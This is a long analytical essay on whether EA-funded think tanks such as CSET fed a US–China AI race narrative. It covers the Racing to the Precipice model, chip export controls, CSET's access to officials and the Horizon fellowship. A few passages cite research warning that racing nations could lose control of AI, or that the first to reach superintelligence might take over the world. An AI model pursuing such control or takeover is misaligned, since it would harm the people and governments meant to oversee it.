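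Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how a race could lead to war. Governments can count an adversary's missiles but can't measure its AI capability, so two countries might each believe they would win. A government might also strike first if it feared that its rival would soon be able to locate its nuclear submarines. Some experts are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligent system from locating them. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might lose a race it had started, and that both countries might lose control of the AI itself in the rush.

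*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry about corner-cutting as a small mathematical model. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Matheny had also researched existential risk, published the paper.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than safety choices do.

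How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. With *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 both know that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other team's is 1.0. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.5. The second team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it almost an even chance of success, and it loses nothing by trying because a rival's victory is worth zero to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level, but only to *s* = 0.5, where its score is 1.0. The second team could match that score only by taking no precautions, and then winning would also be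 worth nothing. The leader still wins, but with a 50% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas in the paper also give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities. With *µ* = 2, it comes to:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
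|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is more likely with more teams and more enmity between them, so they suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were more surprised to find that knowing about capabilities raises the risk. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, even their own, have less reason to take risks than a team that knows a rival is close behind. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own.

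This is an uncomfortable result for CSET, which specialised in measuring China's progress. If the model is right, even an accurate study can raise the risk by showing two rivals that they are close. But the model compares accurate knowledge with ignorance, whereas many American officials in 2019 overestimated China. When *e* = 1, a leader that knows it is a full unit ahead can choose complete safety. If it wrongly thinks its lead is half a unit, it will needlessly halve its precautions, and a study that corrects the mistake makes everyone safer. CSET's 2019 estimate of Chinese research spending was a correction of this kind. An accurate study in 2026 would be less reassuring, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

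The model is very simple. It assumes that all the teams dislike one another equally, that no government can impose rules, and that the race happens once. Later models of similar races reach different conclusions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft about two states deploying a technology that endangers both, examines how a state's position in the race affects its willingness to cut corners. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because each is so afraid of coming second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. These differences must depend heavily on what each model assumes about the prize and the danger, so the models are more useful for showing how a race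 could go wrong than for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

### The charge against EA-funded groups

Jacobin makes the accusation most directly. It says the Biden White House had an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, which used that access to push a "hawkish anti-China agenda" by presenting AI as the new arms race.

Transformer published a more detailed account in May 2026, drawing on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussions of their model. He and his co-authors mostly blame technology companies, but they also name CSET, RAND, Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project as likely influences on the Biden administration.

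Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also funds the journalism centre where the article's author is a resident. The author therefore has some reason to treat CSET leniently, which makes the article more credible when it names CSET. The same interest could help explain why the article is mostly about companies.

Some effective altruists have wondered whether they were to blame. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard from Toner and Ding in 2019, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In an online discussion that followed, one participant searched the report's list of testimonies for people close to the movement and found only one organisation, CSET, with two testimonies. After a quick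 look, they thought neither testimony was clearly for or against an arms race, although the tone seemed vaguely in favour.

Two ambiguous testimonies cannot explain such a drastic recommendation, and a quick look is a weak test. The rest of the discussion offered even weaker evidence. One participant had heard rumours that many people in the policy circles around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but thought they were only 50% likely to be true. Another remembered that the need to beat China was a mainstream view in the movement shortly before ChatGPT. Someone also suggested that people adopted this view after moving to Washington, where it is risky to seem relaxed about China. If so, officials and advisers influenced each other, which is the weakness in Open Philanthropy's original plan.

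The charge holds only if EA-funded groups used the language of a race, officials took that language from them, the race narrative was stronger as a result, and that narrative changed policy.

### How far the groups talked about a race

CSET used the language of competition, for example in the title of its notice about the 2019 hearing. But several researchers at EA-funded centres rejected the idea of a race, including Toner, Imbrie and Kania, and Scharre. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) did predict an arms race, but argued that because AI is general-purpose software, there would be many races with many participants rather than a contest between the United States and China.

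Other CSET work is harder to classify. In Senate testimony in March 2021, Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, called for controls on chip exports "to ensure that democracies lead". He also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom". These goals can conflict, but someone can sincerely hold both, as Danzig did.

The full race narrative appears later and mostly outside CSET. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy". As Transformer describes it, allied countries would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which has many funders besides Open Philanthropy.

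In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to beat China. He had earlier helped to run a grantmaking fund associated with effective altruism. Members of the movement disagree about whether he still represents it, and many objected to parts of the essay. The essay is probably the clearest case of someone with an effective altruist background spreading the race narrative, but it came out five years after CSET opened and is poor evidence about the effects of Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET.

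### Where officials got the idea

China's AI plan of July 2017 alarmed Americans well before CSET existed. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts that some people in the United States took it as the start of a new period of technological competition. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race. Russian president Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and Foreign Affairs described this view in April 2019 as commonplace in capitals around the world. By September 2018, five months before CSET opened, CNAS already treated the US–China face-off as the mainstream media's version of the story.

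Companies such as OpenAI and Scale AI had more to gain from spreading alarm about a race with China than a new think tank did, and they had better access to defence officials. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which takes the story from the New Yorker. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022, and the department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

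The National Security Commission on AI is the hardest of these causes to separate from CSET, because Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET. In 2021 the commission told Americans that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern them. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI, and it called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. However, Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and people from the technology industry dominated it.

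Officials may well have learned from people close to effective altruism that one country could decisively win the AI race, though they probably did not learn to see China as a rival from EA-funded researchers. According to Transformer, senior members of the Biden administration became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, and the idea spread in policy circles that AGI would come soon, arrive suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Writers on existential risk had discussed such ideas for years. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom as well as Aschenbrenner for the claim that the first country to reach superintelligence might take over the world.

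Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, describes a similar change in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that in 2021 and 2022, concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed" into concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach AGI first. This is the most plausible way that fear of catastrophe could have fed a race. Persuading a defence official that AI could be decisive also gives that official a reason to want it first, even if the aim was to encourage caution. CSET published very little about such systems before 2023, so these ideas probably reached officials more through conversations and people changing jobs than through CSET's reports.

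The change of administration in 2025 gives a rough idea of what would have happened without Open Philanthropy's money. Donald Trump's main AI advisers came from a different circle of investors and companies, and some of them rejected the idea that AGI was near, including Sriram Krishnan, who called it "a distraction". Talk of a race with China continued and probably became louder. By then it evidently no longer depended on effective altruists, but it had been established for years, so the comparison cannot show how quickly it would have grown without them.

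### The chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that this work fed the idea of a race. They restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as CSET's staff had urged. Khan proposed controls in several CSET publications, another researcher recommended them in a brief in February 2020, and Matheny urged Congress that September to work with other countries on controlling chipmaking equipment. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the main work on the controls to people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Jacobin concludes that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. That goes too far, because Schmidt's commission had also recommended tighter controls and Matheny had left the White House four months before they appeared.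 The published rule also gave reasons unrelated to AGI, such as China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Still, the government needed people who knew which machines to restrict, and CSET supplied both the research and some of those people. CSET probably had a large influence on the design of the controls, but much less on the government's wish to hold China back.

CSET's defenders see the controls as atypical of its work. In the online discussion after the commission's report, one participant remembered CSET as "very anti-escalatory towards China". This participant said that its early research showed Chinese AI was weaker than Washington believed, and that people in the movement supported the research because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. Another participant replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness and that their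 whole purpose was to beat China. The first participant conceded that the controls' effect was ambiguous, but said they slowed China down without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can make this disagreement more precise. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, and a level of 1 means complete safety. Suppose the lead and the enmity are both 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 1. If controls increase the lead to 0.7 but also raise the enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.7 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%. Controls would reduce the danger only if the lead was initially too small for complete safety and the controls increased it by a larger proportion than they increased the enmity.

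The lead in this formula is also the gap between the best and second-best teams, whatever country they are in. The strongest models are American, so slowing down Chinese developers leaves the front-runners as close together as before. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the race narrative who argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between US companies. In the model, every team has the same enmity, which leaves out the possibility that an American company might mind losing to a Chinese rival more than to a domestic one. Still, anyone who supports chip controls as a way to make AI safer needs another policy for competition among American companies.

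The controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a snowball effect in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The threat to Taiwan is a forecast, but such an increase in hostility could cancel out the benefit of a longer American lead.

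### Is China racing?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the race narrative began as "a fiction" and that its stronger versions circulate almost entirely in the West.

Chinese policy gives this view some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore". The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but with much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026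 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

The word "yet" is important because a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and China could change its policy quickly. But the evidence is much weaker than American officials would need to justify a Manhattan Project, and it suggests that they still have time to avoid provoking the competitor they fear.

### The opposite accusation

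Opponents of AI regulation accuse people who worry about catastrophe of helping China. The bluntest version is that effective altruists want China to win.

Most public versions of the argument concern the effects of regulation rather than anyone's wishes. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that receives money from Meta, said lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

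There is a real problem behind the accusation, one that Muehlhauser himself had raised in 2020. A rule that slows only American companies helps their foreign competitors, and its supporters need to explain why the added safety justifies that. But the claim that the movement wanted China to win does not fit the record, because former CSET staff worked on the most aggressive American attempt so far to slow Chinese AI.

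Jacobin and the opponents of regulation cannot both be right about effective altruists as a whole, but each could be right about some of them, because the movement includes people who favour chip controls, people who would slow down every developer, and people who want both.

### The race as an argument against regulation

By 2024, companies and politicians were using China mainly to argue against rules for AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of the 2023 and 2024 congressional hearings on "Oversight of AI". At one hearing, the chief executive of an AI company told lawmakers not to adopt regulations that China had put in place. Opponents of regulation could therefore argue both that rules would let China get ahead and that rules were a Chinese idea.

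*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from the following year. In Congress, a speaker said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Paris, Vice President Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In its submission for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in support of every proposal, including weaker copyright protection for AI training material.

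The Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan's first sentence says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan proposes to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state laws on AI. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had hoped for nearly the opposite from officials.

Critics object that the idea of a race replaces the normal weighing of costs and benefits. An essay in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI can be useful "on the margin", but argues that race language turns this limited benefit into an absolute duty. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a "critical asset" that brings AI companies government patronage.

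EA-funded researchers were among the opponents of this argument, and Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote their 2023 essay to answer it. But people who want safety rules have also used the language of a race. Berger and Oehlsen, for example, praise a bill called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Such a name may win votes, but it also presents dominance as the goal, and an opponent can then claim that dominance requires fewer rules.

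The race narrative also supports contradictory policies on chips. Amodei used it to argue for stricter export controls. The Trump administration used it while allowing Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip for running AI systems. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how that decision angered many national-security experts. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which means selling as much American hardware as possible.

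If the idea of a race can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it does not determine policy by itself. It makes action seem urgent, and whoever has influence at the time decides what to do. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal through by attaching the word China to it. EA-funded groups had influence under Biden, and the result was chip controls. Their critics have a strong case about that policy, but the deregulation of 2025 came from people who had little sympathy with those groups.

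### Talks with Beijing

The race narrative has made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety measures. When Transformer published its article in May 2026, the two governments were still only considering official talks about AI.

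That September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Rendall and colleagues note that Trump had declared earlier that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

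A president can believe in an AI race and still negotiate with China, as earlier American presidents did with the Soviet Union. This weakens the claim that talk of a race makes cooperation impossible, but not the claim that it delays cooperation. In 2019, CSET's own researchers proposed adding AI safety to existing American talks with China. The two governments didn't announce a dialogue devoted to AI until seven years later, when the technology was far more powerful. The next exchange, due by November 2026, will be the first chance to see whether the incident channel leads the governments to share information about accidents or only to hold more meetings.

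## What credibility and access did the security framing buy?

CSET quickly gained access to officials and still had it in 2025, but there is much less evidence that officials used its advice to make AI safer. Access can mean that officials listen to a think tank without trusting it, that they trust it on computer chips but ignore it on safety, or that they hire its staff, who then work for the government.

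### Being heard

Officials listened to CSET before it had published anything. Toner testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019, three months before CSET released its first papers. She told Wiblin and Harris that the commission had sent questions in advance, and that she took her answers from her colleagues' drafts because they were already working on the same topics.

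The security framing probably made national-security officials more willing to listen, because it began with a problem they were already working on. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner recalled that around 2017 people in AI would give AI-specific reasons why the United States and China were not in a race. Officials were then reorganising their work around competition with China in general. They saw AI as a small part of that competition and treated those arguments as "irrelevant noise".

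CSET reached its 200th briefing for policymakers in May 2020, four months before its 50th piece of analysis. By early 2022, congressional committees had invited its experts to testify a dozen times, and its experts had also advised on parts of the 2021 and 2022 defence authorisation acts at Congress's request. A White House report on semiconductor supply chains cited CSET's research on chip workers extensively in June 2021. The National Security Commission on AI also cited CSET, but this is weaker evidence of its credibility because Matheny was one of the commissioners.

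CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023 and reported giving more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies that year. Its *2024 Annual Report* again mentions hundreds of briefings. These self-reported briefing counts reflect CSET's effort as well as officials' interest, since Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET seeks out the policymakers it wants to brief. Invitations to testify are better evidence of interest, because committees choose the witnesses.

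### Being trusted

CSET's early reputation came from its people and its university. In 2019, before CSET had published any reports, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley told a government agency that CSET promised to be a leading source on technology policy. CHAI, which works on keeping advanced AI beneficial to humans, is openly focused on risk.

Later praise for CSET was based on more evidence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, named CSET its think tank of the year in 2022 and has never given the award to anyone else. Toner told ChinaTalk that other institutions had copied CSET. The Center for Strategic and International Studies now does more translation and data visualisation, and RAND has a large programme on emerging technology and security. RAND's programme may be due more to Matheny himself, who has led RAND since July 2022, than to CSET's example.

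Funding from donors outside effective altruism is another sign of trust. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records a new one-year grant to CSET of $275,000. Open Philanthropy's last general grant averaged about $13 million a year. Hewlett's support suggests that a funder that did not share Open Philanthropy's fears valued the work, but the grant was too small to keep CSET running.

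Most of the evidence that both parties trusted CSET comes from CSET itself. CSET says both the Trump and Biden administrations made significant use of its research on skilled immigration. In the summer of 2021, legislators from both parties proposed a federal centre for translating foreign documents, which CSET took as a vindication of its own translation service.

Toner's standing in Washington also had an unplanned effect at OpenAI. In November 2023, as a member of its board, she voted with three other members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only one of the four with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Because people elsewhere knew her work, people in Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation. She thinks this contributed a lot to the board's ability to act, although Altman soon returned to his job.

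### Being inside

Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021, and at least three of his former colleagues also worked there.

| Person | At CSET | Under Biden | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Three posts on technology and security: deputy assistant to the president, coordinator at the National Security Council, and a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | March 2021 to June 2022 |
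| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security | From early 2021 |
| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI Project | Staff work on AI policy, later special adviser on AI | Hired during Matheny's time there |
| Saif Khan | Semiconductor researcher | On loan to the National Security Council | There by early 2022 |

Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) lists Matheny's three posts and gives 8 March as the date of CSET's announcement. According to CSET, Chhabra's task was to assess America's competitive position in emerging technology. Buchanan joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. Critics see a conflict of interest in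 such arrangements.

CSET also placed people in less senior jobs. By early 2022 it had employed 95 staff and 78 students, and 19 of them, about 11%, had gone on to public service. CSET's examples include Tina Huang, a research analyst who used its fellowship programme to work for a member of Congress with a leading role on AI, and later moved to Stanford. Another is Cindy Martinez, who had advised officials at the Department of Homeland Security before she joined CSET, and who left it for the Defense Department.

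CSET cannot take credit for all of these careers. Martinez and Matheny had both worked in government before, and many Georgetown security studies students would have looked for government jobs anyway. CSET probably had more effect on what these people knew when they entered government than on whether they went. Khan, for instance, had been a technology lawyer, and CSET gave him two years to study chip supply chains before he advised the White House.

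### The testbed

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on technical standards for AI. The responses show how CSET's requests, when it had a chance to press for safety, compared with those of openly risk-focused groups.

CSET (2019) replied on 31 May. It defined a trustworthy AI system as one that consistently works as intended across its prescribed uses. Among the reasons a system might not, it listed attacks, badly specified goals, and differences between training and real conditions. It also warned that competition could push developers to put speed before caution. There were no common measures of these problems, so CSET advised NIST to research how systems fail and how to measure the likelihood of failure before writing standards.

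Its main proposal, made three and a half years before ChatGPT, was a National AI Testbed, a secure platform with data, code and environments for testing AI systems. OpenAI had recently withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. CSET suggested that vetted researchers could use the testbed to study a model like that without its release to the public.

NIST acknowledged in its draft plan that testbeds were important, but apparently did not propose a national one, since CSET (2019) sent a second letter in July urging the agency to add it. CSET also wrote that companies in a hurry to sell products might neglect safety standards, citing MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measured the speed of AI training but not its safety.

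The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent NIST a joint response on 6 June, a week after CSET's first letter. The first two groups were openly concerned with large-scale risk. Like CSET, the three groups asked for a national testbed and warned that the market would not pay for enough safety research. They were more direct about the source of the danger, writing that "increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks". They also wanted safety standards to cover research and development, not only finished products, and suggested a standard declaration in which developers would state which unintended side effects of an AI agent they had considered.

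The risk-focused groups also appealed to the national interest. The joint response discussed how the United States could lead in standards and help its companies abroad. CHAI recommended Danzig's "Technology Roulette" to NIST for its argument that international standards protect American interests. So a group could be open about its worries and still use security arguments when writing to a government agency.

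None of the 2019 letters led to a testbed soon. Arnold and Toner were still recommending one in July 2021, and that summer CSET (2021) sent NIST more comments, this time for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the government made voluntary testing agreements with AI companies that are close to what CSET had suggested for GPT-2. By then four years had passed and many people wanted such testing, so the 2019 letters probably had little to do with the agreements.

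In this case the security framing gave CSET no advantage over the risk-focused groups, but this is weak evidence because anyone can answer a public request for comments. Any advantage CSET had was in private briefings and government posts, where influence is harder to trace.

### What officials did with the advice

Most of the influence that CSET can document was on immigration, the chip industry and the technical workforce. CSET says its recommendations on semiconductors were included in the CHIPS for America Act. Its advice probably counted most on the 2022 export controls, but Toner told 80,000 Hours that even there officials had paid too little attention to chipmaking equipment, the subject of CSET's research, and too much to the chips themselves.

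Some of the help was modest. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET asked officials what information they would need to enforce them and whether they had it. In another case, a government agency was choosing between the terms "generative AI", "large language model" and "foundation model" for an influential document. Toner told ChinaTalk that the agency said a CSET explainer had directly affected its choice. Such wording can determine which systems a policy covers. The agency's choice is one of the few cases in which officials themselves reported the influence, though only Toner's account is public.

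President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the most important safety measure that a former CSET researcher was in a position to influence. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Buchanan was advising the White House on AI at the time, but ChatGPT had by then made AI a priority for the whole administration, which might well have issued a similar order without him. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

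Counting briefings or former staff cannot settle such questions. An adviser can attend every meeting without persuading anyone, or argue for a decision that would have been made anyway. Even changing a decision may not make a catastrophe less likely. For example, better information on how to restrict investment in China makes that policy more effective, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the policy itself does.

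The evidence is discouraging on the fear that mattered most to Open Philanthropy. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Toner whether the American military was discussing AI systems that act as independent agents, and she said the idea was still "sort of too sci-fi for the military". CSET had been briefing defence officials for six years, but it had told them very little about such systems before 2023, so her answer is poor evidence that they would have refused to listen.

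### When catastrophe became an open subject

Toner told 80,000 Hours that the big change in Congress came with the release of ChatGPT, and that AI became "the main character on Capitol Hill" in 2023 and 2024. Many members were learning the basics at first, but in the six to twelve months before the interview they had talked more about superintelligence. She was not sure why, but guessed that people had become better informed, that detailed, opposing scenarios had made the disagreements easier to follow, and that the heads of AI companies had begun to speak openly about what they expected.

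Her explanation does not mention security think tanks. The Center for AI Safety, which was open about its focus on risk, did not need a general's endorsement for its May 2023 statement on extinction. The most useful signatories were leading scientists and the people building the technology. In hindsight, concern about catastrophe became respectable in Washington mainly because of a popular product and its makers' public warnings, neither of which Open Philanthropy could have counted on in 2019.

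Risk-focused groups had some access before then too. Jeffrey Ding, from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, testified at the same 2019 hearing as Toner, though about China. A witness's subject may therefore have mattered as much as their institution, although a centre devoted to extinction risk would have had trouble regularly producing experts on subjects like China.

CSET still had some advantages after 2023. It had specialists in Chinese and a data team, which by 2025 had collected nearly 3,000 Chinese military AI contracts. Officials told CSET that they valued its research on the Pentagon's use of AI partly because they could send anyone a link to it, while their own reports were often classified. CSET also has no house view, so an official who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe has less reason to dismiss its work as campaigning. Toner said she valued working with people from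 outside the AI safety community because they did not share its assumptions and could notice its groupthink.

That independence left CSET less prepared to advise on frontier AI. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her team were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is near and will change everything. CSET was only then hiring someone to work on frontier AI, while RAND was already researching AGI. After 2023, officials who wanted advice on the most capable systems could go to risk-focused groups, RAND or the AI companies instead.

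### Under Trump

CSET kept its access to Congress after Trump returned to office. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) says that Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee on trade secrets and Hannas to a Senate committee on Chinese technology transfer. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at CSET's October conference. CSET says its study of Chinese military contracts informed Congress's oversight of chip exports. One of its directors told the BBC that the administration's AI Action Plan contained promising ideas that CSET had already recommended.

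Nearly all of this was about China. Toner spoke at a hearing whose title included the words "Global AI Arms Race", six years after she had told another panel that it was too early to talk of one. CSET also used security arguments to support regulation. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, three CSET researchers argued in The Hill that the ban would hold back innovation and endanger national security. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, a margin too large to attribute to any single think tank.

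CSET responded to the administration's request for information on skilled immigrants, but it could no longer persuade the administration on immigration, one of its first and strongest subjects. Toner told 80,000 Hours that measures deterring such immigrants, along with cuts to science funding, were among the administration's most damaging for American competitiveness. She thought the practical case for skilled immigration had been lost in the wider campaign against immigrants. CSET had gained a hearing on the subject in 2019 by making a security argument, but that argument could not outweigh one of the president's main promises.

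Toner said that by 2025 AI companies had hired more lobbyists in Washington, and that the agreement that China was the main rival had begun to weaken, partly because Trump's own position was unclear and his AI advisers wanted to sell China chips. She welcomed the wider range of opinion. But CSET had built much of its standing on its knowledge of China, and she told ChinaTalk it was no longer certain that competition with China was the main goal of American security policy. She put more trust in specialists inside government agencies, who she said still wanted evidence and responded to it.

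## Did the security framing hide the funder's motives?

Open Philanthropy published its worries about advanced AI together with the grant to CSET, so its motive was never secret. But many officials who read CSET's reports probably did not know about those worries, and critics have called that concealment. They often also complain that the funder's money bought influence over government staff and their agenda, and that its donors' financial interests conflicted with the public's. Each of these three complaints needs its own evidence, because a donor can hide a harmless motive or be open about a conflict of interest.

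### What officials could have known

Open Philanthropy's public grant page, filed under risks from advanced AI, described the funder's fear of accidents and arms races and showed that Helen Toner had worked there. A reporter could have written about all of this in 2019 without leaked documents.

But an official had little reason to open the page. CSET's reports gave little hint of the funder's fears, and even its 2021 overview of AI safety did not mention extinction. To learn why a philanthropist had paid for a report, an official would probably have had to look up the centre's donors and then read the funder's website.

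How much this matters depends on how the official used the report. The funder's motive doesn't affect whether CSET estimated China's research budget correctly, because CSET explained its method. The motive is more relevant to why a new think tank was studying AI.

Leaving a funder's deepest reasons out of a briefing is not deceptive if the reasons given are real. It would be deceptive to deny the motive, remove it from view, or give two audiences contradictory accounts. By this standard, CSET's launch was not deceptive. Its researchers did study chips, China and skilled workers, and they published so little about catastrophe before 2023 that the security work can hardly have been a cover for something else.

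### The Horizon fellowship

The charge of concealment is stronger against a later project, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This non-profit places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries for a year or two. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. One of Horizon's co-founders had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

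The best-known investigation of the fellowship is *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico on 13 October 2023. It found that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees.

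Bordelon took some of these details from Horizon's own website, where a secret operation would be unlikely to publish them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder when it interviewed the year-old organisation.

But Bordelon also found that, by the time of the investigation, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included a sentence about catastrophic risks. The sentence had appeared in an August 2022 document, in which Open Philanthropy said the candidates it would consider included people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview.

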